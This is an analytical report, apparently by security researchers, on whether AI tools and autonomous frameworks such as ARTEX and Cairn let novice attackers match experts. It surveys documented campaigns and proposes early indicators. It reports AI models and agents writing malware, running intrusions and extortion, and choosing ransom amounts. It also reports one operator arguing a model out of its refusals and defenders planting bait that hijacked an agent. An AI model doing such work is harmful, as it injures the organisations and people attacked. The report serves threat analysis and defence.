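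The attacker used AI at every stage, with at least two commercial models writing tools, planning attacks and suggesting next steps. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that the attacker's own tools couldn't. CyberInsider names DeepSeek and Claude among the models and describes a custom program that passed information to the models during live intrusions.

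The attacker also used software written by others. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the same server was running CyberStrikeAI, a free framework that connects AI to more than 100 security tools. A developer in China published it on 8 November 2025, and Team Cymru last saw it on the attacker's server on 30 January 2026. The attacker therefore adopted it within 12 weeks of its release, months before ARTEX and similar frameworks spread among attackers in the autumn. Team Cymru also saw traffic from the server to a FortiGate device, but that doesn't show how much of the campaign the attacker ran through the framework.

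The attacker reached many networks but rarely got far against good defences. Their notes record repeated failures to exploit known flaws inside victims' networks. Some victims had installed the fix, others had closed the service, and some flaws didn't affect the version in use. At one organisation, the attacker admitted in the notes that the most important systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually abandoned such targets for easier ones.

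### How investigators judge skill

AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as "low-to-medium". It relied on several signs, each of which could have another explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests low skill | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code with pointless comments and neat formatting that broke on unusual input | The attacker hadn't improved what the AI wrote | Skilled people also accept code that is good enough |
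| Failure to repair exploits or adapt when a network differed from the plan | The attacker relied on the AI's knowledge | Some of the targets would have stopped a skilled attacker too |
| Quick retreat from well-defended victims | The attacker had no other ideas | With hundreds of other victims, moving on makes sense |
| Plans, passwords and stolen data left unencrypted on a public server | The attacker didn't know how to stay hidden | Some skilled criminals are careless |

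The failure to adapt is the best evidence, because it shows what happened when the AI's plan stopped working, though the model of the work-averse attacker also predicts that anyone who attacks large numbers of ordinary targets will retreat. The style of the code is much weaker evidence, because it shows that an AI probably wrote the program but not whether the person could have written it unaided.

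AWS says the number and variety of the tools would normally indicate a well-funded development team. Investigators realised that the attacker was less capable only because they could also read the notes. This kind of mismatch between an attacker's tools and skill may be a useful warning sign.

The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs, so "low-to-medium" here doesn't mean a complete beginner. The AI-written plans cited academic research on hacking agents. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker followed the subject, but a model could have added the citations on its own.

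It is also hard to say how much of the campaign was due to AI uplift. AWS believes that an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the work inside victims' networks, where the attacker kept asking for help. It is less clear for the 600 break-ins, because automated password guessing long predates language models and nobody knows how many of those devices the same person could have reached with older tools.

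### What attackers asked their models to do

AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor log a user's prompts on the computer running the tool. In August 2026, Cisco Talos described a large collection of these logs and related files that attackers had carelessly left behind. The logs can be better evidence of an attacker's skill than finished software, because they show whether the attacker specified a design or just told the AI "u do it".

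Talos assessed each operator separately.

| Operator's project | Skill, in Talos's judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool that needed constant repair |
| Bulk email system | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate as a developer | A working system whose messages always failed an authentication check |
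| System for collecting passwords and other secrets | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate developer | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| Security testing, possibly without permission | Junior to intermediate tester, weaker developer | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, with no successful login |

The first operator is the clearest novice. Their questions about their own tool showed they didn't understand how it worked, and they couldn't fix it without the model. But they already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, so even a half-working tool could have hurt someone.

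Skilled users got much further. A framework called Hephaestus let its operators run an attack without human intervention, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. In campaigns over several months, they used it to break into a number of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Cisco Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines how much they can achieve with AI.

This resembles the experiment with Kenyan business owners, in which AI helped those who were already doing well. But the comparison is partly circular. Talos judged the operators' skill partly by the quality of their software, citing, for example, the password collector's unreliable code, so those it considered unskilled would tend to have worse tools. The operators were also attempting different things, unlike the participants in a trial.

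The bulk emailer shows why a single label such as "novice" can mislead. This person left nearly all the programming to AI, but understood how email providers limit senders and contributed several ideas to the system's design. The beginners in the CrimeBB study could get code but didn't know how to run a criminal business. AI that writes software may therefore help experienced fraudsters before it helps complete newcomers, even though both would count as novices at programming.

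Some operators handed almost all of the work to an AI agent. In two long sessions, a Chinese-speaking operator supplied goals and occasional hints while an agent took more than 4,200 actions, most of them commands it chose itself. The agent found a way to view recordings from live camera services without an account, but then repeatedly failed to take over one of the servers. The agent thus replaced much of the operator's skill, but only for the easier part of the job.

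An attacker's use of AI doesn't prove that AI made the attack possible. A Turkish-speaking operator was paid for mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with as many as 582 connected at once. The operator used AI throughout their servers, but none of the recovered conversations linked it to the mining tools, so that income shouldn't be counted as uplift.

Cisco Talos found that safeguards often failed against novices and skilled users alike. The safeguards still caused some trouble for the operator of the website-flooding tool. After building a basic version, the model started refusing requests, and the operator had to argue for each repair, which a programmer could have made by hand.

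Talos does not say how many logs or operators it sampled, or how it chose them, except that it tried to cover a wide range. Its cases show what some novices managed to do, but can't show what share of attackers were novices.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

AI developers can see their customers' requests even when attackers don't leave a server exposed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which probably excludes many people who gave up early.

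Of the 832, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. The difference matters because many of LockBit's affiliates had malware but were held back by the work they had to do inside the victim's network.

The figure could be low even if Claude was useful for this work. Many attackers never get into a network, with or without AI, and Anthropic may have banned some users before they reached that stage.

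Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their requests and tools. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts at each level, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 560 or the 54 were novices. The closest figures are in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which reports that the least-skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20.

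Anthropic also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user, including their intent and skill, and up to 35 on how much the model could help and how much the user could automate. The last 30 reflected actual or potential harm. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

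A weak correlation could mean that AI is closing the gap between novices and experts, but inaccurate skill grades could also produce one, because random errors in a measurement weaken its correlation with everything else. An expert who lets an agent do the work may reveal little expertise, so a lazy request does not reliably indicate an unskilled person.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second six. Attackers asked for less help with phishing and more with work that implied they were already inside a network. Guru and colleagues say that more people of low and medium skill were using Claude in live operations. With numbers, this would be direct evidence of novices catching up, but they give none.

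They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score is also an imperfect measure of change in attackers. It includes the model's capacity to help, so a more capable version of Claude could raise the average even if the same people kept making the same requests.

One group, a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have revealed the danger. The group was dangerous because its operators had built software that let Claude Code carry out long stretches of an intrusion, while people set the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data.

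### Extortion by one operator

By the summer of 2025, a criminal had used Claude Code to run attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The operator stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting the victims' files.

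Claude Code looked for targets, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen records. It also studied victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. LockBit's affiliates had to work out their own ransom amounts, so the agent took over some of the judgement that ransomware services had left to their customers.

Anthropic says one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team, but it does not rate the operator's skill. The operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods for several stages of an attack, which suggests experience unless a model helped write the file. The case is good evidence that AI can replace colleagues, but much weaker evidence that it can replace training. Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid.

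A ransomware seller in the same report looks more like a novice. The seller, based in Britain, had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't write the encryption or fix problems without Claude. Unlike the developers of Metasploit and the exploit kits, this seller seems to have been unskilled. Anthropic describes no attacks by the seller's customers.

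An attacker who depends on AI is not necessarily a novice. The report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The two people used the model in similar ways but differed in how much they understood.

### A criminal zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password. Several criminals had planned to use it against large numbers of victims. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

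Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity rating that the model had apparently invented. Similar signs appeared on the FortiGate attacker's server, but Google describes the people involved in this case as "prominent" criminals. AI-written code looks much the same whoever asked for it, so investigators need other evidence, such as an attacker's track record, to judge skill.

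A less established attacker did something similar at about the same time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14. With Claude's help, the hacktivist used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw against at least four sites.

If the hacktivist was a novice, the lag for this capability may have been close to zero. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. However, it doesn't say what the hacktivist could do without AI, and a good programmer who used Claude to save time could equally have written the custom software.

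Investigators sometimes know enough about an attacker's background to avoid this problem. In another case from the same report, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group's automated research into network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. These operators were young, but at least one had relevant training, so the case is better evidence about AI speeding up skilled people than about newcomers.

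Age alone is a poor guide to an attacker's skill. Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million membership records from an internet café chain, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). The boy had made the program used in the attack with ChatGPT. He told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun, which sounds more like a hobbyist than a beginner. *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that police also arrested a company employee in the case, who denied some of the allegations.

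In another case, a 15-year-old used ChatGPT to help write a program that cancelled about 46,000 accounts at a streaming service, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026). We can't tell from either boy's age what he could have done without a chatbot.

### Who gets caught and which cases become public

Many of these attackers were discovered through their own mistakes. One example is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records*, the security company Gambit discovered the attack when it found an intruder's conversations with Claude openly accessible online. Expert Insights attributes the attack to one person, while Live Science describes a small group.

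If novices make such mistakes more often than experts, they will be over-represented in the cases investigators find. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that investigators find their records | 50% | 5% |
| Attackers found | 10 | 4 |

Novices make up 20% of these attackers but 71% of those found. The real chances of discovery are unknown, so nobody can correct the published cases for this bias.

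The choice of what to publish creates other distortions. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse." A novice who failed to make a program work would not qualify, so reports selected this way will include too many successful novices relative to unsuccessful ones. They will probably also include too many unusually capable groups.

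Each company also sees a different subset of attackers. Anthropic sees people who use Claude, but not those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Experienced attackers may be more likely to run their own model, since they know their requests to Claude could expose them. Amazon and Cisco look for attackers' servers and files, so they learn little about attackers who remove this evidence.

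These companies also have commercial interests. Amazon and Cisco sell security products, and Anthropic sells models that it promotes as well safeguarded. An unskilled person made dangerous by AI is a striking story for all three to tell. Labels such as "unsophisticated" therefore deserve more caution, especially where a company hasn't explained its reasons, but these interests are no reason to doubt the dates or the number of devices.

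A biased set of cases could still reveal a trend if the bias stayed the same from year to year, but AI has probably changed it. Attackers who use an agent often leave a transcript of every question they needed to ask, while someone who used Metasploit in 2010 left traces on the victim's network but no such transcript. Investigators would therefore recognise more novices after 2025 even if the number of novice attackers had not changed. This problem should affect Anthropic's skill grades for the 832 accounts less, because the company had records of requests in both halves of the year, but it would have to publish the grades for each half separately for readers to see a trend.

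## ARTEX and other free attack frameworks, autumn 2026

CyberStrikeAI, the free framework that the FortiGate attacker was running in January, was an early example of a type of software that spread quickly among attackers in autumn 2026. The best-known examples are ARTEX and Cairn. Both are open-source tools that use AI agents to do most of a penetration test, in which a security team attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. If packaged agents let novices catch up with experts almost immediately, the first signs should have appeared then.

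### What ARTEX and Cairn do

The user gives ARTEX a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. ARTEX creates several agents that specialise in different hacking tasks (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). The agents plan an attack, look for weaknesses, try possible ways in and share what they find. When one approach fails, they try another, and Sabin notes that they can continue around the clock without constant supervision.

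*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Cairn works in a loop. The model reviews the facts it has confirmed, chooses one action and runs it, and the framework records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options or when the user stops it. In the attacks Zorz covers, a single operation lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

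A Metasploit user has to choose the exploit and decide what to do once inside, whereas these frameworks leave both decisions to an AI model. The user connects the model to the framework, so the same copy of ARTEX can become more capable whenever a developer releases a better model, while an exploit kit improved only when its seller added exploits.

### Who used them, and when

In the earliest of the ARTEX and Cairn campaigns, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn in August and September for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and broke into or took data from ten of them. The campaign was one of the last to become public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it on 12 November in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that this was intelligence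 gathering linked to China, and thinks one person or a small team ran all 25 operations.

Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, was using ARTEX by September. On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked the group to an attack on the software company ConnectWise. Storm-0940 had taken over the identities of several ConnectWise applications, which customers had already allowed into their Microsoft 365 systems. The group reached more than 2,250 customer systems and made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Microsoft figures reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

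Most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). When it succeeded, the group sometimes had privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation.

The first public ARTEX case was a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported on 7 October that an unidentified attacker had stolen data in the campaign. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a much larger operation by Vapor Panda, a group linked to China. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reported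 that it carried out extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries.

The clearest evidence of criminal use comes from Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Between 3 October and 5 November, the honeypots captured requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' memory of the campaigns they were running. Moses describes the findings in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026).

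*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes another campaign, ARTEX-Harvester, whose purpose is less clear. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Google's cloud security company Wiz, link one ARTEX operator to activity at more than a dozen organisations, with varying confidence. The campaign is one of about a dozen that Wiz is tracking.

| Known activity in 2026 | User | Framework | Published by |
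|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 January | FortiGate attacker, probably after money | CyberStrikeAI | Team Cymru |
| August and September | Probable intelligence gatherers linked to China | Cairn | Unit 42, 12 November |
| From September | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | ARTEX | Microsoft, 21 October |
| By 7 October | Unidentified attacker of South Korean finance | ARTEX | CrowdStrike, 7 October |
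| 3 October to 5 November | Criminals | ARTEX | Moses, 13 November |
| 17 to 27 October | Vapor Panda, linked to China | ARTEX | CrowdStrike, 29 October |
| Late October to mid-November | ARTEX-Harvester, motive unclear | ARTEX | McCarthy and Ramati, 23 November |

Google's assessment changed within about two months. In September, its analysts described forward-leaning attackers as beginning to move from simple prompts to agents, according to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026). By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used frameworks with several agents, and that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

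The FBI issued its own warning on 13 November, listing targets in government, healthcare, telecommunications, law, defence, finance and semiconductors. The FBI said some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had given the same figure for Storm-0940 three weeks earlier, so the two may be describing some of the same attacks.

### Did states come first?

According to the earliest dates investigators have published, a group aligned with the Chinese state was using ARTEX in September and criminals were using it by 3 October, a gap of between a few days and about a month. The gap is nine weeks at most if counted from the first Cairn operations in August. Either group could have started sooner than these dates.

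The order reverses if CyberStrikeAI also counts, because the FortiGate attacker was using it seven months before the Cairn operations. AWS judged that attacker to be financially motivated, with low-to-medium skill. One case doesn't establish that criminals usually use these frameworks before states do, but it makes it hard to argue that they can only start after states have.

Language may also partly explain the order in which groups adopted ARTEX. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) reports that the original has a Chinese interface, though other developers have since published versions in other languages. Chinese-speaking groups could have adopted it first simply because they could read it.

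States and criminals therefore seem to have adopted these tools at almost the same time. That doesn't show that experts and novices did, because criminal groups can include experienced professionals. Arete's *ARTEX Pentesting Platform Abused by Cybercriminals* reports broad adoption by financially motivated attackers but doesn't describe how skilled they were. Public reports show that experts were using ARTEX effectively by September, but they give no comparable date for novices.

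### Could a novice succeed with ARTEX?

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that these tools had outsourced hacking ability and that "now you only need the intent to be successful". Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, another security company, said, "Even my grandmother can use it." Meyers joked that she would need to speak Mandarin.

Starting an attack seems to take very little knowledge. The Cairn attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also concludes that such frameworks lower the skill threshold for attackers. In August, Cisco Talos had found that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Both can be true if the frameworks let more people begin while skilled users still get further.

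Succeeding against real organisations is harder, but the Cairn campaign suggests that it doesn't require the best models. Zorz reports that 13 of the operations ran on GLM-5.2 and the other 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had stalled partway through the simulated company network, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had not got as far. Yet the attackers got into or took data from more than half of the organisations they targeted. At an American teachers' union, the framework's logs recorded access to more than a million member records.

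Many real targets were evidently easier than AISI's network. The attackers exploited weak passwords, exposed cloud services and flaws that had long been public, and they could take valuable data without completing a 32-step attack. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. Meyers similarly said that the agents had found no new types of vulnerability, which is reassuring only for organisations that have fixed the old weaknesses.

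However, the Cairn attackers contributed more than their short instructions suggest. They used a customised version with exploitation abilities that the public one lacks. Before one operation, somebody had also collected addresses and shared passwords for a supplier's remote-access system. A novice might have bought these from an access broker, but downloading Cairn wouldn't have provided them. The ten breaches therefore don't show how well the public version would have worked for a beginner.

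The success rate from one campaign also doesn't carry over to others. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) says CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises by Vapor Panda. Nine out of 200 is under 5%, compared with 53% for the Cairn campaign. But Vapor Panda may have only tested passwords at many of the 200 organizations, and other compromises may have gone unconfirmed, so the difference doesn't show which tool or group was better.

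Agents also make mistakes that a beginner may not notice. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) describes two tests by the Danish security company Baldur. In the first, its researchers used a decoy to make ARTEX attack the computer it was running on. In the second, they planted bait on a website. ARTEX began to identify the bait as a possible trap but eventually ran a program that gave the researchers control of its computer.

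ARTEX does not isolate itself from the rest of the user's machine. An expert would probably know to run it on a disposable machine, whereas a novice might expose personal files and evidence of other attacks. Baldur's tests show that defenders can exploit this weakness, but not how often they do.

Stealth may matter less than it used to. Storm-0940 caused more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone, and almost 98% of the activity in that campaign returned an "account locked" response. A careful human intruder would probably have stopped. But John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that criminals may only need to steal something valuable before defenders stop them. If an agent can steal it in three hours and the victim takes a day to investigate an alarm, the agent's user doesn't need to know how to avoid triggering the alarm.

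Together with RAND's retest, this is good evidence that a novice could use a framework to break into some badly defended organisations. The claim that an attacker needs "only the intent" goes further than the evidence, because the user still has to get the software running and pay for a model, and a criminal has to turn stolen data into money. Breaking into an organisation that can defeat the agent may also take a skilled attacker.

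### Have novices succeeded?

The users that investigators can identify are mostly experienced. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda have both been active since 2021, and they used AI to do more of what they could already do. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) lists the methods that Storm-0940 was already using and says the change was in pace. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) describes Vapor Panda's campaign as a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, which avoided computers with software for detecting intruders.

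Novices are more likely to be among the users nobody has identified. McCarthy and Ramati stress that ARTEX activity comes from many unrelated operators. They describe broad, opportunistic campaigns in which agents try many kinds of attack on many organisations at once and openly label their work as penetration testing. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

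This noise comes largely from the software, so it is only weak evidence that an attacker is a beginner. Attackers' failure to secure their own systems is similarly weak evidence. ARTEX originally left its control panel open to the internet unless the user changed the settings, and many never did. McCarthy and Ramati cite a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of more than 1,400 exposed panels. But Vapor Panda, an experienced espionage group, also occasionally exposed its tools, target files and agents' transcripts.

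In the only successful attack described in detail from the ARTEX-Harvester campaign, the attacker went from stolen credentials for a code repository to control of the victim's cloud systems. A person would have needed skill to do this without the agent, but the victim's records can't show whether the operator planned it or merely watched the agent do it.

An operator's logs can help separate the two. McCarthy and Ramati used leaked logs to describe another attack from both sides, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller. But even a one-line instruction in a log doesn't reliably indicate a novice.

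As in the FortiGate case, the operator's response when the agent gets stuck is more informative. The Cairn attackers apparently switched to a stronger DeepSeek model for targets that a weaker one had failed to breach, which takes money but no knowledge of hacking. Correcting the agent's mistake about a network would be much better evidence of expertise. If an operator could only repeat the original goal and then gave up, that would point to a novice, particularly across several targets.

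A surge in attacks doesn't show who is behind them either. By the end of October, Wiz had linked nine publicly disclosed incidents to the use of agents, and by 23 November it had linked another 20. Requests for its incident response team tripled, and Hultquist said some firms in the industry were turning work away. But victims may disclose an attack weeks after it happens, and publicity about ARTEX probably made investigators more likely to recognise it. Some large attacks in the same period had no apparent connection with AI, including one that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day.

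Experts alone could account for a large increase because the frameworks let each of them attack many more targets. Vapor Panda targeted 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. The experts' greater reach could delay the shift even if thousands of novices began attacking, as an invented example shows.

| | Experts | Novices, few attempts | Novices, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
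| Monthly attempts per person, before | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly attempts per person, with a framework | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Success rate | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Added successful attacks per month | 450 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Novice share of added attacks | – | 47% | 82% |

In the middle column, 4,000 newcomers carry out 400 successful attacks a month, which is still less than half of the increase. If they ran their agents as heavily as the experts do, they would account for most of the increase without becoming more skilled. The timing of the shift could therefore depend on how many attempts novices can afford.

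So far, there is little public evidence that novices have succeeded with these frameworks. The FortiGate attacker is the closest documented case, but was not a complete beginner. Novices may well be among the criminals that Amazon recorded or the operators that Wiz is tracking.

### What is free and what still costs money

Earlier attack services charged for the packaging itself.

| | Blackhole, 2012 | LockBit's lite panel, 2024–25 | ARTEX and Cairn, 2026 |
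|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the package | $500 for a month's rental | $777, plus 20% of ransoms | Nothing |
| Who gets into the target | The kit, if a visitor's browser is vulnerable | The affiliate or an access broker | The agents |
| Other main needs | Malware and visitors to infect | Skill inside the network | An AI model and a computer to run the framework |
| If the supplier disappears | The rented service stops | The service stops | Existing copies still work |

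The frameworks do some of the work that held back many of LockBit's affiliates, without a fee or vetting. The main remaining expense is the model, and its cost can be hard to predict. According to Trent, Vapor Panda's agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for planning alone in one intrusion. At hypothetical prices, that would cost $140 at 10 cents per million tokens or $4,200 at $3 per million. The higher figure is more than four times the lowest budget on RAND's scale.

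Vapor Panda was attacking valuable targets, so most novices would need to spend less. RAND's agent finished its exercises for under $20. But an agent can waste money on a hopeless target for days, and a beginner may not know when to stop it. The Baldur tests show that defenders could increase this waste by giving agents something useless to attack.

Attackers can avoid paying for AI models by stealing access to them. Sabin reports that Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models and then running further attacks with the stolen access. People who can't steal credentials themselves can more easily buy discounted AI accounts on the underground market.

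If each theft paid for the next attack, a campaign could grow quickly. This would favour experts at first, because attackers have to pay for every attempt until one succeeds, and a novice might fail 20 times before then. The experts' advantage would shrink as models got cheaper. It would largely disappear for anyone with a computer powerful enough to run a good open-weight model at home, though few beginners are likely to own one.

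### Why removing ARTEX did not stop it

ARTEX's developer, a Chinese security engineer, publicly objected to its use in attacks. In a statement on 8 October, the developer denied any responsibility for those crimes and said the project was meant for learning, research and authorised testing. The developer also said that public updates would end and the code would become closed source. The original repository disappeared that month.

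Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the statement. By then, other people had copies of the code, and Cox spoke to several who were still distributing it in November. McCarthy and Ramati count hundreds of forks, copies that other developers can change and publish separately. After the removal, Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running ARTEX. Some may belong to legitimate testers or researchers, and one attacker can use several, so 4,100 is not a count of attackers. But it is far more than the number of publicly described campaigns.

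The end of official updates matters less for ARTEX than it would have for the Blackhole exploit kit. Blackhole's customers depended on its operators for servers and new exploits, and they lost the service when Russian police arrested its author. ARTEX spread more like Babuk's leaked ransomware builder, which worked without its original developers. It should also age more slowly than an exploit kit, because its agents can look for whatever weaknesses a target has and users can connect a newer model.

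Removing the original could still slow down some beginners. They now have to find a copy and trust the stranger who supplies it, and they are less able than an expert to check it for hidden malware. But some copies are easier to use than the original. The translated versions, for example, help people who can't read Chinese.

Companies that host AI models can still ban customers who connect those models to attack frameworks, but the customers can switch to an open-weight model. In the Cairn campaign, neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused to help.

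## Indicators that could reveal the shift early

In autumn 2026, investigators could see that attacks using free frameworks were increasing, but they rarely knew how skilled the attackers were. A *leading indicator* of the shift would have to change before novices caused widespread harm. Tests can show early on what novices are able to do, but not whether anyone is using that ability to commit crimes. Records of real attacks can show this, but they often arrive late and seldom include the attacker's skill level.

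### More attacks or more attackers

Most records count attacks, and the count can double for different reasons. In this invented example, monthly attacks rise from 200 to 400.

| | Operators | Attacks each | Total attacks | Added attacks by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 4 | 200 | – |
| Expert scaling | 50 | 8 | 400 | 0 |
| New entry | 100 | 4 | 400 | 200 |
| Some of both | 80 | 5 | 400 | 150 |

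Suppose 50 people carry out cyberattacks and the number of attacks doubles. The same 50 people may be attacking twice as often (expert scaling), or 50 more may have joined them (new entry). Counting attacks can't distinguish these cases. Counting operators can, but it doesn't show whether the newcomers are novices or professional programmers who have just turned to crime.

Expert scaling can happen quickly. CyberInsider describes a case from Google in which one attacker used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours.

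Investigators usually attribute attacks to the same operator when the tools, internet addresses and habits match. But a hundred strangers running the same copy of ARTEX leave similar traces, so an investigator may mistake them for one group.

One attacker can also look like many. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who took 53 sets of fake cloud credentials from a small network of honeypots. Over six days, the thief used six rented machines and gave between 43 and 473 false identities in each run. hrbrmstr attributed the thefts to one operator because every run followed the same pattern. That inference is reasonable for a private script, but it would fail for a free framework that thousands of people can download.

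A single intrusion may also involve several people. SecurityBrief's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026) says investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, were seeing rapid hand-offs early in attacks. If an access broker breaks in and sells the access to a beginner, the attack may look in the records like the work of one skilled intruder.

Two companies could estimate the number of operators without finding them all, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

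estimated operators = (number seen by company A × number seen by company B) / number seen by both

If company A sees 30 operators, company B sees 20 and 12 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 50. If A later sees 40 and B sees 30, with 12 still in both, the estimate is 100. The companies could easily make mistakes when comparing their records. Mistaking two ARTEX users for one would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Failing to recognise someone who had changed addresses would make the estimate too high. Careless novices, whom both companies would find easily, would also push the estimate down.

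### Eleven candidates

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Leads or trails harm | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated novice trials on fixed tasks | What beginners can do with AI | Researchers, government institutes, AI developers | Leads, if results appear quickly | Participants' practice with AI, refusals by the model |
| Agents run by untrained people | Whether the user's skill still matters | The same groups | Leads | Targets that are too easy |
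| Open-weight gap | How soon a capability escapes its developer's control | Anyone who tests the models | Leads | Choice of test, slower progress by closed models |
| Packaging | How much a user still has to know | Code-hosting sites, internet-scanning companies | Leads | Legitimate testers, curious downloaders |
| Beginners' forum questions and prices | Where beginners get stuck and what they buy | Forum archives, security companies | Can lead | Supply, moves to private channels |
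| Banned accounts by attack stage | What attackers ask a model to do | AI developers | Leads slightly | Better detection, moves to open-weight models |
| Agent traffic at honeypots | Use of agents against exposed systems | Cloud and security companies | Moves at about the same time | Expert scaling, ordinary scripts |
| Capable tool, operator who can't fix it | The skill of one attacker | Investigators, AI developers | Leads, if found in early cases | Carelessness, hard targets |
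| Time from disclosure to mass exploitation | How fast attacks spread | Security companies | Trails slightly | Expert automation, earlier publication of exploits |
| Victim size | Whom attackers can reach or choose to attack | Police, insurers, incident responders | Trails | Reporting habits, better defences at large firms |
| Arrests | Who committed a particular attack | Police and courts | Trails, often by years | Police priorities, attackers' mistakes |

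### Tests of what novices can do

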